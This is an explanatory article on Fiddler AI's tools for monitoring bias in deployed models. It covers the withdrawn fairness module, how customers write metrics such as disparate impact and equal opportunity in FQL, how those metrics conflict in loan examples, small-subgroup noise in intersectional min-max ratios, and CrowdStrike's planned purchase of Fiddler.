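# Fiddler AI's tools for monitoring bias and fairness in deployed machine learning models

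## What are Fiddler's fairness tools, and what is left of them?

Fiddler AI, a company in Palo Alto, California, sells software for monitoring deployed machine learning models. Customers can use it to check whether a model treats groups of people differently, such as by approving fewer loans for women than for men. A built-in module calculated several measures of fairness automatically until Fiddler withdrew it in 2024. Customers who want a fairness metric now have to write the formula, which the general monitoring product then calculates. In November 2026 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler, mainly for its work on AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks with little supervision).

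### How model monitoring works

Fiddler monitors a model using records that the customer sends. Each time a lender's model assesses an applicant, for example, the lender sends Fiddler the prediction and the inputs, such as income and existing debts. The lender adds the outcome label (what actually happened, such as whether the borrower repaid) once it is known, which may be months or years later. Fiddler then charts these records over time. Cartacio and Sharma (2024), in *Release Notes*, list the standard charts: performance (how often predictions are right), traffic (how many predictions arrive), data drift (whether the data have moved away from a reference set, such as the training data) and data integrity (missing or malformed values). The customer can also set a threshold on a metric and receive an alert when the metric crosses it.

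Monitoring repeats a pre-launch bias test on a model's live decisions, so it can catch bias that develops after launch. A lender's applicants may change from one year to the next, for example, and a model that treated two groups alike in the first test may stop doing so.

That requires one more column in the record for a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. A group is people who share a value of one protected attribute, such as women, and a subgroup is people who share values of two or more, such as Black women. Fiddler takes its list of twelve protected attributes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. The list is loose, because alongside age, disability and religion it includes harassment and retaliation, which are things an employer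 does rather than characteristics of a person.

Suppose now that 100 women apply for a loan, and that the model approves those it predicts will repay. The figures are invented.

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 45 true positives | 5 false positives |
| Model refuses | 25 false negatives | 25 true negatives |

"Positive" means that the model predicted the favourable outcome, and "true" means that the prediction was right. The 25 false negatives, women who would have repaid but got no loan, have the best grounds for complaint. The pass rate is the share of a group that the model gives the favourable outcome. Here it is 50 in 100, and the lender can calculate it on the day of the decision. The lender can't calculate the other counts until it has outcome labels. It may never get them for the bottom row, because it does not normally find out whether an applicant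 it refused would have repaid. A fairness metric compares figures like these with the same figures for men.

### The built-in fairness module

In its old documentation, Fiddler described the module as in "preview mode" and asked customers to get in touch for early access. The module covered only classification models, which sort cases into classes such as "approve" and "refuse", and only those that used structured data (tables of rows and columns). This excluded models that predict a number, such as an insurance premium, and models that process text or images.

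The product calculated four fairness metrics for every subgroup that the chosen protected attributes produced. Disparate impact and demographic parity compare pass rates, while group benefit and equal opportunity also use outcome labels. The product then summarized the spread between subgroups in a single number. By default it also showed a chart of the model's outcomes and performance in each subgroup, with a table as an option. All of this worked on both stored datasets and live predictions.

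Fiddler also had two displays that showed only the data, intended for use before training a model. The label distribution showed how often each outcome occurred. The other display, a matrix of mutual information, addressed a problem that the four metrics do not cover.

The problem is that deleting the race column from a model's inputs does not remove race from the data. Where people of different races live in different places, a postcode carries much of the same information, and a model can pick up the difference from there. An input of this sort is a proxy. Mutual information measures how much one column reveals about another. For a protected attribute A and an input X it is

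I(A; X) = Σ p(a, x) · log₂ [ p(a, x) / (p(a) · p(x)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values, p(a, x) is the share of people with both values, and p(a) and p(x) are the shares with each value separately. If the columns have nothing to do with each other, p(a, x) equals p(a) · p(x), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total. Fiddler displayed a normalised version. Fiddler's *Fairness*, a guide to the module's screens, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the dependency is perfect.

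Suppose there are 100 applicants, 50 from each of two racial groups, living in two postcodes. If all of the first group live in the north and all of the second in the south, the value is 1. If both groups split evenly between north and south, it is 0. If 40 of the first group live in the north and 40 of the second in the south, it is about 0.28. Postcode is still a strong proxy for race in that last case, because anyone who guessed an applicant's race from it would be right four times in five, but a customer who treated only values near 1 as a warning would miss it.

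The matrix had other limits. It compared each protected attribute with one input at a time, so it could miss inputs that reveal race only in combination. It also described the dataset rather than the model. The model might ignore the postcode altogether, so the customer still had to find out which of the suspect inputs it used.

### The withdrawal

Fiddler ended the module with little notice in its documentation. Cartacio and Sharma's entry for version 24.8, dated 18 June 2024, has nothing about fairness. They mention the removal only in their entry for version 24.13, dated 10 September 2024, in one line that gives no reason: "Fairness was decommissioned in v24.8, and the documentation has now been removed."

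By June 2024, customers had been able to build most fairness metrics themselves for nearly six months. Judging by this order of events, Fiddler may have seen little point in maintaining a separate preview feature. Version 23.6 had opened custom metrics to all customers in November 2023. A custom metric is a formula that the customer writes and the product calculates over time. In December, version 23.7 added functions that count true and false positives and negatives. At the end of that month, version 24.1 added segments, which are saved filters that pick out part of a model's data, such as applicants who are women over 60.

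Fiddler later published a fairness page again. Much of it repeats the old one word for word, including the definitions of the four metrics, but the offer is different. Fiddler used to write "Fiddler provides the following fairness metrics", but it now introduces the same four as "some popular metrics" and invites customers to "define your fairness metric of choice".

| | Built-in module, until 2024 | Current product, November 2026 |
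|---|---|---|
| Formula | Fiddler supplied four metrics | The customer writes a custom metric |
| Subgroups | The product formed them from the protected attributes | The customer defines them as segments |
| Outcomes and performance by subgroup | A chart appeared by default | Fiddler suggests that the customer track them |
| Summary of the spread between subgroups | The product calculated it | The page offers none |
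| Mutual-information matrix | Part of the module | The page offers none |

Fiddler did not edit the current page thoroughly. It still writes there that it "extended the classical metrics" and allows several protected attributes at once, but these claims described the module and make little sense without it. However, customers can now use any formula that the query language can express and set alerts on it, and the page no longer restricts fairness work to tabular classification models. Fiddler's *How to Track Fairness and Bias In Predictive and Generative AI* illustrates the new method with a custom metric for demographic parity in loan approvals and recommends putting such metrics on dashboards for risk and compliance staff.

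In September 2025, more than a year after the withdrawal, Fiddler was still promising "standard intersectional fairness metrics such as disparate impact, equal opportunity, and demographic parity" in its marketing piece *Deliver Responsible AI*. (Intersectional means that the metrics cover subgroups.) Most buyers would take this to mean that the metrics come with the product, which was no longer true. Fiddler could defend the wording on the grounds that customers can write the metrics themselves.

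Customers who build their own fairness checks also depend on the product's general features. Fiddler's *Release 26.30*, the newest entry in the company's changelog at the start of December 2026, limits a single request for chart data to 20 queries for a predictive model, so a customer who runs one query for each of 30 subgroups must split them across two requests. The release also fixed a more serious fault. Since version 26.17, alert rules for predictive models that customers set up in Fiddler's newer interface had stored the wrong identifier for PagerDuty, a service that calls on-call staff. Those rules, including any fairness alerts among them, never paged anyone, although the form still showed PagerDuty as selected.

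### What other vendors supply

Ready-made fairness metrics are still available elsewhere. DataRobot, which sells a platform for building and running models, has a fairness tab for models in use. According to DataRobot's *Set up fairness monitoring*, the customer picks the columns that hold protected attributes, names the favourable outcome, chooses a metric from a list and sets a threshold. The product then calculates the metric for each protected attribute over time. It works only with binary classifiers, which are models with two possible outcomes, so its scope is about as narrow as that of Fiddler's old module.

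Databricks, a data platform company, asks slightly more of the customer, who must write a true-or-false expression such as "age < 25". The product treats people who satisfy the expression as the protected group and compares them with everyone else. According to Databricks' *Monitor fairness and bias for classification models*, the product automatically calculates four metrics, including the difference in false positive rates, and the customer can set alerts on them.

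Ready-made metrics also have risks. By default, DataRobot classes a model as "At Risk" when more than one protected attribute is below the threshold, and as "Failing" when more than two are. On a literal reading, a model that falls below the threshold only for sex would trigger neither warning unless the customer changed the setting. Still, DataRobot and Databricks are responsible for the formulas they supply, whereas Fiddler leaves that responsibility to the customer. A mistake in the customer's formula will still produce a plausible chart.

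### Checks on generated text

Fiddler also markets a quite different feature as fairness. For language models, which write text in reply to a prompt, it offers to detect racist and sexist content. The feature developed from enrichments, Fiddler's term for extra columns that the product adds to a customer's records by analysing the text in those records. Cartacio and Sharma record a toxicity enrichment that was available on request in October 2023 and in beta from March 2024. According to its later guide, Fiddler uses the Fiddler Trust Service for this detection, a set of its own models that score prompts and responses. A customer can define a segment that collects responses with biased language and have the product alert a moderator.

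Such a check examines the wording of one text at a time, and it needs neither the user's protected attributes nor an outcome label. A fairness metric for loans compares rates across many decisions, so it requires data on which group each applicant belongs to. Each method can miss problems that the other would detect. If a bank's chatbot steered women towards smaller loans than men with the same income, always in courteous language, every response would pass a check for sexist content, and only a comparison between the groups would reveal the pattern. A single slur would trigger the text check but would not change the group averages.

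Fiddler does suggest bringing the two closer by using segments and custom metrics to break down the text models' scores. A customer that knows its users' sex could then compare how often women and men receive offensive replies. This would compare groups, but only on the wording of the replies, so it would not find the smaller loans. The guide also gives no figures on how often Fiddler's models miss racist or sexist text or flag harmless text.

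### The sale to CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike announced its purchase of Fiddler in early November 2026 at its conference in Barcelona, without disclosing the price. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that put it at $400 million, and adds that CrowdStrike will pay mostly in cash, with some stock handed out over time. Fiddler's technology is to become Falcon Observe, part of the Falcon security platform. According to *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026), the company expects to complete the deal in the quarter ending 31 January 2027. As of early December 2026, there was no report that it had done so.

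CrowdStrike is buying Fiddler for its work on agents. In the headline and summary of its announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) promises "agent observability", so that a business can see what each agent did and why, and prove that it kept to its task. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, called the product a flight recorder. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) likewise describes Fiddler as testing agents for risks before launch and then blocking malicious prompts and harmful output. Deutscher, Otto and Alspach do not mention fairness or predictive models such as those that lenders use.

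Fiddler was already moving in that direction, and most of the new features in its latest releases concern agents, guardrails (filters that block unwanted prompts and responses) and access control. Customers with predictive models can still send in their records, draw charts and set alerts, which is all they need to build their own fairness metrics. CrowdStrike has not yet said whether Falcon Observe will keep those functions.

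## How are the four group metrics calculated and tracked?

The current product defines the four metrics the same way the old built-in module did. Fiddler leaves the choice of metric to the customer and warns that no model can do best on all four at once. A lender therefore needs to know what each one measures before setting an alert.

### Definitions

The disparate impact ratio is the lower of two groups' pass rates divided by the higher, so it lies between 0 and 1. With pass rates of 0.3 and 0.4, it is 0.75. Demographic parity requires the two pass rates to be equal, which is true exactly when the ratio is 1, so a customer gains nothing by tracking both. The names can be confusing. For example, Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, gives "disparate impact" as another name for demographic parity.

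Equal opportunity compares true positive rates. In lending, the true positive rate is the proportion of people who would repay that the model approves:

true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN),

where TP is the number of true positives and FN the number of false negatives. Fiddler introduces equal opportunity more broadly, as the idea that all people will be "treated equally or similarly", but the formula ignores everyone who would default.

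Group benefit compares the number of people the model approves with the number who would repay:

group benefit = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN),

where FP is the number of false positives. At 1, the model approves as many people as would repay, though they need not be the same people. Above 1, it approves more. Two groups are equally treated on this metric if their values match, even if both are far from 1.

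### A loan example

As an invented example, suppose a lender's model assesses 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, and someone knows which refused applicants would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| True positives (approved, would repay) | 480 | 160 |
| False positives (approved, would default) | 120 | 40 |
| False negatives (refused, would repay) | 120 | 40 |
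| True negatives (refused, would default) | 280 | 260 |
| Share who would repay | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Pass rate | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Group benefit | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The model treats the groups equally on equal opportunity and group benefit but not on pass rates, where the disparate impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67.

That is below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment guidelines. The EEOC is close to withdrawing those guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a group's pass rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest rate among the groups. Four-fifths of 0.60 is 0.48, so group B would need 240 approvals and has 200.

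If the lender approves the 40 people in group B whom the model wrongly refused, group B's pass rate rises to 0.48 and the ratio to 0.80. But this creates gaps on two metrics that showed none before. Group B's true positive rate rises to 1.0, against group A's 0.80, and its group benefit rises to 240 / 200, or 1.2.

It could reach the same ratio in worse ways:

| Change | Ratio | True positive rate, A and B | Group benefit, A and B |
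|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Approve the 40 in B who would repay | 0.80 | 0.80 and 1.00 | 1.0 and 1.2 |
| Approve 40 in B who would default | 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 1.0 and 1.2 |
| Refuse 100 more in A, 80 of whom would repay | 0.80 | 0.67 and 0.80 | 0.83 and 1.0 |

Giving loans to 40 people who will repay breaks equal opportunity, but giving them to 40 who will default does not. Refusing more of group A raises the ratio of pass rates without helping anyone in group B, so a customer who charts the ratio should also chart both pass rates.

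All three changes leave the ratio at exactly 0.80, where the wording of the rule matters. The Code of Federal Regulations treats a ratio "less than four-fifths" as the sign of adverse impact, so 0.80 avoids it. Fiddler writes that the ratio has to be greater than 80%, so 0.80 would fail.

### Why the metrics conflict

The conflict comes from the difference in repayment rates: 60% of group A would repay, but only 40% of group B. A group's pass rate is its approvals divided by its applicants, and its group benefit is its approvals divided by those who would repay. It follows that

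pass rate = group benefit × repayment rate.

If two groups have the same group benefit, the ratio of their pass rates must equal the ratio of their repayment rates, which is 0.67 here. Demographic parity and equal group benefit can both hold only if the repayment rates are equal (or if the model refuses everyone). Even a perfect model, which approved everyone who would repay and nobody else, would have a true positive rate of 1 and a group benefit of 1 in both groups, but the ratio of its pass rates would still be 0.67.

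Equal opportunity is less restrictive, because it doesn't limit how many eventual defaulters the model approves. The lender could keep group B's true positive rate at 0.80 and raise its pass rate to 0.60 by approving 300 people, of whom 160 would repay and 140 would default. Demographic parity and equal opportunity would then both hold. But 47% of group B's loans would default, compared with 20% of group A's, and group B's group benefit would be 1.5. So Fiddler's warning is right for this lender, although some pairs of metrics are compatible.

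The choice of which metric to relax depends partly on why the repayment rates differ. If group B defaults more often because lenders have charged it higher interest, then choosing equal true positive rates means accepting the effects of that higher interest as a fair starting point. On the other hand, a loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal, so a higher pass rate isn't always a benefit. None of the four formulas includes the cause of a default or the harm it does.

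### Errors that group benefit can hide

Group benefit also has a weakness, because wrongful approvals can offset wrongful refusals. A group with 100 true positives, 100 false positives and 100 false negatives has a group benefit of 200 / 200, or 1.0, the same as groups A and B. Yet the model refuses half of the people who would repay, and half of the people it approves will default.

Group benefit equals the true positive rate divided by precision (the share of approved people who repay). This is 0.80 / 0.80 = 1 for group A and 0.50 / 0.50 = 1 for the new group, so comparing group benefit would show no difference, even though someone who would repay has an 80% chance of a loan in group A and a 50% chance in the new group. Customers who use the metric also need to track the true positive rate.

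### Writing the metrics in FQL

In the current product, customers write these metrics in Fiddler Query Language (FQL), whose formulas resemble those in a spreadsheet. FQL has row-level functions, which return a value for each record, and aggregate functions, which return one value for many records. A custom metric must produce an aggregate or a combination of aggregates, because a chart plots one number for each period.

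Suppose that each record has a column called `applicant_group`, with the value A or B, and a column called `Prediction`, with the model's estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves anyone at 0.5 or above. The pass rate for all applicants is then

```text
average(if(Prediction >= 0.5, 1, 0))
```

The inner function turns each approval into a 1 and each refusal into a 0, and the average of these is the share approved. The disparate impact ratio needs this figure for each group separately:

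```text
least(
  average(if(applicant_group == 'A', if(Prediction >= 0.5, 1, 0), null)),
  average(if(applicant_group == 'B', if(Prediction >= 0.5, 1, 0), null))
)
/
greatest(
  average(if(applicant_group == 'A', if(Prediction >= 0.5, 1, 0), null)),
  average(if(applicant_group == 'B', if(Prediction >= 0.5, 1, 0), null))
)
```

An example in Fiddler's *Custom Metrics* confirms that `average` skips missing values, which are written as `null`, so each average covers only one group. Fiddler shows its own demographic parity formula only in a screenshot. The formula above follows the published syntax, but customers should first test it on records where they already know the answer. It should return 0.67 for the 1,500 applicants in the example.

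The true positive rate is simpler, because FQL has a function for it under its other name, recall. A customer can write `recall()` or spell it out:

```text
sum(if(tp(), 1, 0)) / sum(if(tp() or fn(), 1, 0))
```

Here `tp()` and `fn()` are true for records that are true positives and false negatives. Group benefit is `recall() / precision()`.

Several plausible formulas give wrong answers. Fiddler defines `count` as the number of records that have a value, true or false, so `count(tp())` would not return the number of true positives. The functions `min` and `max` work across individual records, not groups, so they would not compute the disparate impact ratio. Fiddler gives `min(Prediction) / max(Prediction)` as an example of a ratio. For a lender, this would divide the lowest applicant score by the highest.

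Misreading "positive" can cause a more serious mistake. Many credit models predict default rather than repayment. For these models, a true positive is someone the lender rightly refused, and `recall()` measures the share of future defaulters the model flags. To find the share of good borrowers who are approved, the customer would have to divide true negatives by the sum of true negatives and false positives. The pass rate would also need reversing, since a low score means approval.

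The threshold must also match the one the lender actually uses. `recall()` accepts a different threshold, as in `recall(threshold=0.7)`, but `tp()` does not. If loan officers can override the model, a formula based on `Prediction` gives the model's pass rate, not the lender's. To measure its own rate, the lender would have to send its final decision as a separate column.

### Segments, time windows and alerts

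A segment is an FQL expression that is either true or false for each record, such as `applicant_group == 'B'`. Fiddler's *Segment* recommends segments for fairness analysis and gives an example that selects adults aged 18 to 35. To compare two groups' true positive rates, the customer can add `recall()` to a chart twice, once with each group's segment. Fiddler allows up to six queries on one chart, which is enough for both pass rates, both true positive rates and the ratio.

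The ratio should not have a group segment, because its formula uses records from both groups and a segment for group B would exclude everyone in group A. A segment on something else, such as applicants in California, gives the ratio within that state.

The customer then chooses a time window, such as the last 90 days, and a bin size of an hour, day, week or month. The product calculates the metric separately for each bin. With monthly bins, a one-year chart of the ratio has 12 points.

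To set an alert on the ratio, the customer selects the custom metric, a bin size and a comparison, which in Fiddler can be either absolute (against a fixed number) or relative (against an earlier period). For the four-fifths rule, the comparison should be absolute, with a critical threshold of 0.80 and perhaps a warning at 0.85. A relative alert would miss a ratio that stayed at 0.67 every month.

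The same limitation affects alerts on the true positive rate. An alert on `recall()` with a segment for group B can go off when that group's rate falls below, say, 0.75, but it does not compare group B with group A. If both groups' rates fell below 0.75 together, the alert would go off even if the gap between them had not changed. If group A's rate rose from 0.80 to 0.95 while group B's stayed at 0.80, the alert would not go off. To be alerted to the gap, the customer has to put both groups into one formula, as in the ratio above.

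Fiddler does not let customers edit a custom metric or saved segment after creating it, because a change could make existing alerts inconsistent. Anyone who finds a mistake in a metric has to create a new metric and a new alert rule. Testing a segment inside a chart before saving it is safer, because the customer can still change it there.

### Refused applicants and late outcomes

The loan example includes outcome labels for refused applicants, but a lender normally doesn't have these, which makes the equal opportunity and group benefit metrics unreliable. Without those labels, the data contains no false negatives, so the true positive rate becomes 480 / 480 for group A and 160 / 160 for group B, or 1.0 for both. If the model had wrongly refused 140 good borrowers in group B instead of 40, the group's real true positive rate would drop to 0.53, but the chart would still show a flat line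 at 1.0.

Group benefit also loses its meaning. Without false negatives, it is the number of approved loans divided by the number of those loans repaid, which is 1.25 for both groups in the example. A customer could still use it to tell whether one group's loans go bad more often, but not whether the model was refusing the wrong people.

Guessing the missing labels does not solve this. If the lender marks every refused applicant as a defaulter, the true positive rate remains 1.0. Fiddler tells customers to leave unknown outcomes empty, because dummy values produce wrong performance metrics. To get better evidence, the lender could, for example, approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and accept some losses. It could also estimate the outcomes and keep the estimates in a separate column. According to Cartacio's *Release 23.7 Notes*, custom metrics can use a chosen column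 as the target, so `recall(target=estimated_repayment)` would calculate the rate from those estimates, though the rate would be only as reliable as they are.

Approved applicants do produce labels, but the labels arrive late. To add one to an existing record, the lender needs the event ID it used when it first sent the prediction. Fiddler shows no performance metrics for a period until labels arrive, and recalculates them as more come in. Each record keeps its original date, so an outcome that arrives in December for a January decision changes January's metrics.

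The first labels can be misleading, because a default may occur within months while full repayment takes the whole term of the loan. Suppose after a year the lender has labels for all 40 defaults among group B's 200 loans, but only 20 borrowers have repaid early. Group benefit is then 60 / 20, or 3.0, and it will fall to 1.25 as the remaining borrowers finish paying. Until then, a gap between groups A and B could reflect different loan lengths rather than how the model treats applicants.

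Customers can set an evaluation delay on alerts so that the product waits for more data. Fiddler's documentation is inconsistent about the unit. *AlertRule*, a reference page for Fiddler's Python software, gives the delay in minutes, but the specification for direct requests gives it in hours, with a maximum of one year. A setting of 720 could therefore mean 12 hours or 30 days. Even a full year would be too short for a lender that waits for a three-year loan to end. If new data changes an alert that has already gone off, Fiddler revises the alert and sends another notification.

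Neither problem affects the disparate impact ratio, which needs no outcome labels.

### Small numbers

The ratio becomes unreliable when a bin contains few applicants. Suppose the lender uses weekly bins, and in a typical week 30 people apply from group A and 15 from group B. The model approves 18 and 9 of them, so both pass rates are 0.60 and the ratio is 1. If it approves two fewer people from group B the next week, the ratio falls to 0.78 and triggers the alert. With 500 applicants from group B, as in the larger example, the model would have to approve 61 fewer for the ratio to fall below 0.80.

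Chance alone would cause many such alerts. If each applicant from group B has a 60% chance of approval, and group A stays at exactly 18 approvals out of 30, the ratio drops below 0.80 in about 30% of weeks. This is partly because the formula always divides the lower rate by the higher, so the ratio can't exceed 1, and an unusually good week for group B lowers it just as a bad week does.

The four-fifths rule has an exception for this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a larger difference may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A common test divides the difference in pass rates by the variation to expect from chance:

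z = (p_A − p_B) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ],

where p_A and p_B are the two pass rates, p is the pass rate for everyone together, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants. Statisticians usually call a difference significant if z is beyond about 2 in either direction. In the week with a ratio of 0.78, z is only 0.85. For the original 1,500 applicants it is 7.3, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for that gap.

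The simplest precaution is to use a longer bin, although a real problem will show up later in a monthly figure than in a weekly one. The customer can also build a minimum number of applicants into the metric. Fiddler's *Custom Metrics* includes an example for version 24.2 that puts an aggregate inside an `if` condition. The same pattern could return `null` when either group has fewer than 100 applicants, but the customer should check how the alert rule handles an empty result before relying on it.

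## How does Fiddler measure bias against combinations of attributes?

A model can give every race and both sexes the same pass rate and still treat some subgroups much worse than others. Suppose a lender's model assesses 100 applicants from each of four subgroups, with these pass rates:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Black | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Both races | 45% | 45% | 45% |

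The disparate impact ratio is 1 between men and women, and also 1 between Black and white applicants, yet a Black man is twice as likely to get a loan as a Black woman. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to secure a result.

As a real example of bias against a subgroup, Fiddler cites research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru on software that classifies faces by sex. The software made more mistakes on women than on men, and did worst on darker-skinned women, whom it misclassified about 30% of the time.

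### The worst-case method

The built-in fairness module used a method that two Fiddler employees developed with Avijit Ghosh, a research intern at the company. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Form the subgroups by combining every value of each protected attribute. Two races and two sexes make four.
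2. Choose a metric, such as the pass rate.
3. Calculate it for each subgroup.
4. Divide the lowest value by the highest.

The result is the min-max ratio, which is 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.5, in the loan example. It would be 1 if all four pass rates were equal.

Ghosh and colleagues base the method on the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities are justified only if they benefit the worst off. They also extend it beyond yes-or-no decisions. For a model with several possible outcomes, they calculate a ratio for each outcome and keep the lowest. For a model that predicts a number, they measure how much the predictions differ between each pair of subgroups and keep the largest difference.

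The old documentation treated disparate impact separately. For this metric, Fiddler divided each subgroup's pass rate by every other subgroup's and displayed the smallest ratio. Four subgroups give 12 ratios. In the loan example, each ratio is 0.5, 1 or 2, so the smallest is again 0.5.

The two calculations always agree. A fraction is smallest when its numerator is as low as possible and its denominator as high as possible, so for pass rates p₁, p₂ and so on,

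smallest pᵢ / pⱼ = lowest pass rate / highest pass rate.

Disparate impact was therefore the same as the min-max ratio for demographic parity. Fiddler was right that if this ratio is above 80%, the ratio for every pair of subgroups is too.

### The bar exam example

Ghosh and colleagues tried the method on an existing model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. They compared false negative rates, which here means the share of successful candidates whom the model expected to fail:

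| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.95% | 0.24% |
| Black | 6.53% | 3.87% |
| Hispanic | 2.68% | 0.72% |
| White | 1.49% | 0.38% |

The rate for Black men is 27 times the rate for Asian women, which gives a min-max ratio of about 0.04. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model is unfair on this metric. They also point out that Black women have a higher rate than white, Asian or Hispanic men, although women as a whole have a lower rate than men.

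However, a customer who tested only race or only sex would still have found large gaps, so this is not a case of fairness gerrymandering. The ratio was 0.36 between the sexes and 0.40 between white and non-white candidates. Within each race, women also had a lower error rate than men. The subgroups show where the errors are concentrated.

The ratio also depends heavily on the choice of metric. The true positive rate is 1 minus the false negative rate, so it is 93.5% for Black men and 99.8% for Asian women. The min-max ratio for equal opportunity is 0.94, which looks close to equal. Both figures are correct because Black men are much more likely than Asian women to suffer this error, but it is uncommon in every subgroup.

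The lowest error rate, 0.002398 for Asian women, may also rest on very few people. One error among 417 women would give that rate. Ghosh and colleagues do not report the counts, but if there was only one error, a second would have made white women the subgroup with the lowest rate and raised the min-max ratio by more than half, to about 0.06.

### Fiddler's credit card demonstration

Fiddler demonstrated the built-in module with a model that approves or rejects credit card applications. It started from a public dataset of 45,985 clients, replaced the data on sex and race with artificial values, and drew each client's income from a distribution that depended on both. Half the clients were men, 70% were Caucasian and 5% were Pacific Islanders.

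When Fiddler selected sex alone, none of the four metrics indicated unfairness. When it selected race alone, every metric except group benefit did. A designer who had chosen group benefit in advance would therefore have passed the model on both attributes. When Fiddler selected race and sex together, the model did poorly on all four metrics. It treated Pacific Islander men especially badly compared with Caucasian men.

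This shows that the module could display a gap that single-attribute tests missed. Because Fiddler built the link between income, race and sex into the data, the data cannot be used to estimate how often real credit models have such gaps.

It is also normal for the min-max ratio to fall somewhat when a customer adds an attribute. A group's pass rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' pass rates, so at least one subgroup's rate is at or below the group's and at least one is at or above it. Splitting groups can therefore lower the ratio but never raise it. The same holds for the true positive rate and group benefit. The size of the fall matters, as does how much of it is due to chance.

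### Small subgroups

Chance affects results more as subgroups shrink. Two sexes and five races make ten subgroups, and adding four age bands makes 40. A lender with 1,000 applicants would then have an average of 25 in each.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For a true pass rate of 0.5 and 25 people, it is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10.

Two subgroups that the model treats identically could easily show pass rates of 0.4 and 0.6. The ratio would be 0.67, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

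The problem grows with the number of subgroups because the method compares the highest and lowest pass rates. If every subgroup has 25 people and a true pass rate of 0.5, the ratio will typically be about 0.67 with four subgroups, 0.55 with ten and 0.4 with 40. To raise the ratio to about 0.8 with 40 subgroups, the lender would need about 380 people in each, or about 15,000 in total.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) tested several summaries of this kind, including the inverse of the min-max ratio, for which they cite Ghosh and colleagues. They simulated 5,000 people in equal groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150. Every summary exaggerated the true differences, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. A customer who compared the ratio for five races with the ratio for 40 combinations of race and age could therefore wrongly conclude that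 the combinations revealed extra bias.

Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance of the rates across groups instead, because they can subtract the part that chance explains:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error.

In the example with 25 people per subgroup, chance produces an observed variance of about 0.01 and the average squared standard error is also about 0.01, so the corrected variance is about zero. For a model trained on US census data, the true positive rate seemed to differ significantly between racial groups and between age groups before the correction, but after it the researchers could not rule out that the rates were the same.

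Others keep the gaps but test whether chance could explain them. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a measure that counts only the part of a subgroup's gap that exceeds its margin of error. If the whole gap is within the margin, the subgroup adds nothing to the total. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a method for finding the subgroup size below which no result could prove bias. That size depends on the lender's overall refusal rate. If the lender refuses half of all applicants, four refusals out of four are inconclusive at the usual 5% level, because chance would produce them one time in 16. If it refuses 90%, even 28 out of 28 are inconclusive.

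A fixed threshold can miss real differences between large subgroups too. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that ignoring sampling error can lead analysts to miss harms as well as raise false alarms. For example, pass rates of 45% and 50% in two subgroups of 10,000 are very unlikely to differ by chance, but their ratio of 0.9 would not trigger an alert set for ratios below 0.8.

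Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the problem of small subgroups and suggest that later research add significance tests. They also object to leaving out small minorities or merging them into a general "protected" category, because this can hide discrimination against groups such as Indigenous or trans people. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) describes another approach, by Kearns and colleagues, which weights each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's size. This reduces noise, but serious mistreatment of a very small subgroup hardly affects the result.

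The method also requires each person to belong to exactly one subgroup. Ghosh and colleagues note that it handles multiracial people badly and that customers must divide age into bands. The choice of bands can change the ratio.

### Levelling down

The min-max ratio uses only the two most extreme subgroups. With ten subgroups, the ratio is 0.5 whether one has a pass rate of 30% and the other nine have 60%, or nine have 30% and one has 60%. The built-in module partly made up for this by also charting the outcomes of every subgroup.

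As with two groups, a lender can also improve the ratio by treating the best-off subgroups worse, which philosophers call levelling down. In the opening example, refusing 23 more white women and 23 more Black men would lower their pass rates to 37% and raise the ratio to 0.81, though nobody would be better off. Raising the lower pass rates from 30% to 36% and the higher ones from 60% to 80% would benefit all four subgroups, but the ratio would fall to 0.45.

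*Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) raises this objection against differential fairness, which also compares the best-off and worst-off subgroups. It adds that levelling down is harder to notice when there are many subgroups. Most people then belong to neither of these two subgroups, so making the model worse for the best-off one has little effect on overall performance.

The objection also weakens the method's basis in Rawls's principle, which concerns how well the worst off do. Under that principle, the change that raised their pass rate to 36% is an improvement, while the one that left it at 30% is not. The lowest pass rate alone would reflect the principle more faithfully than the ratio does.

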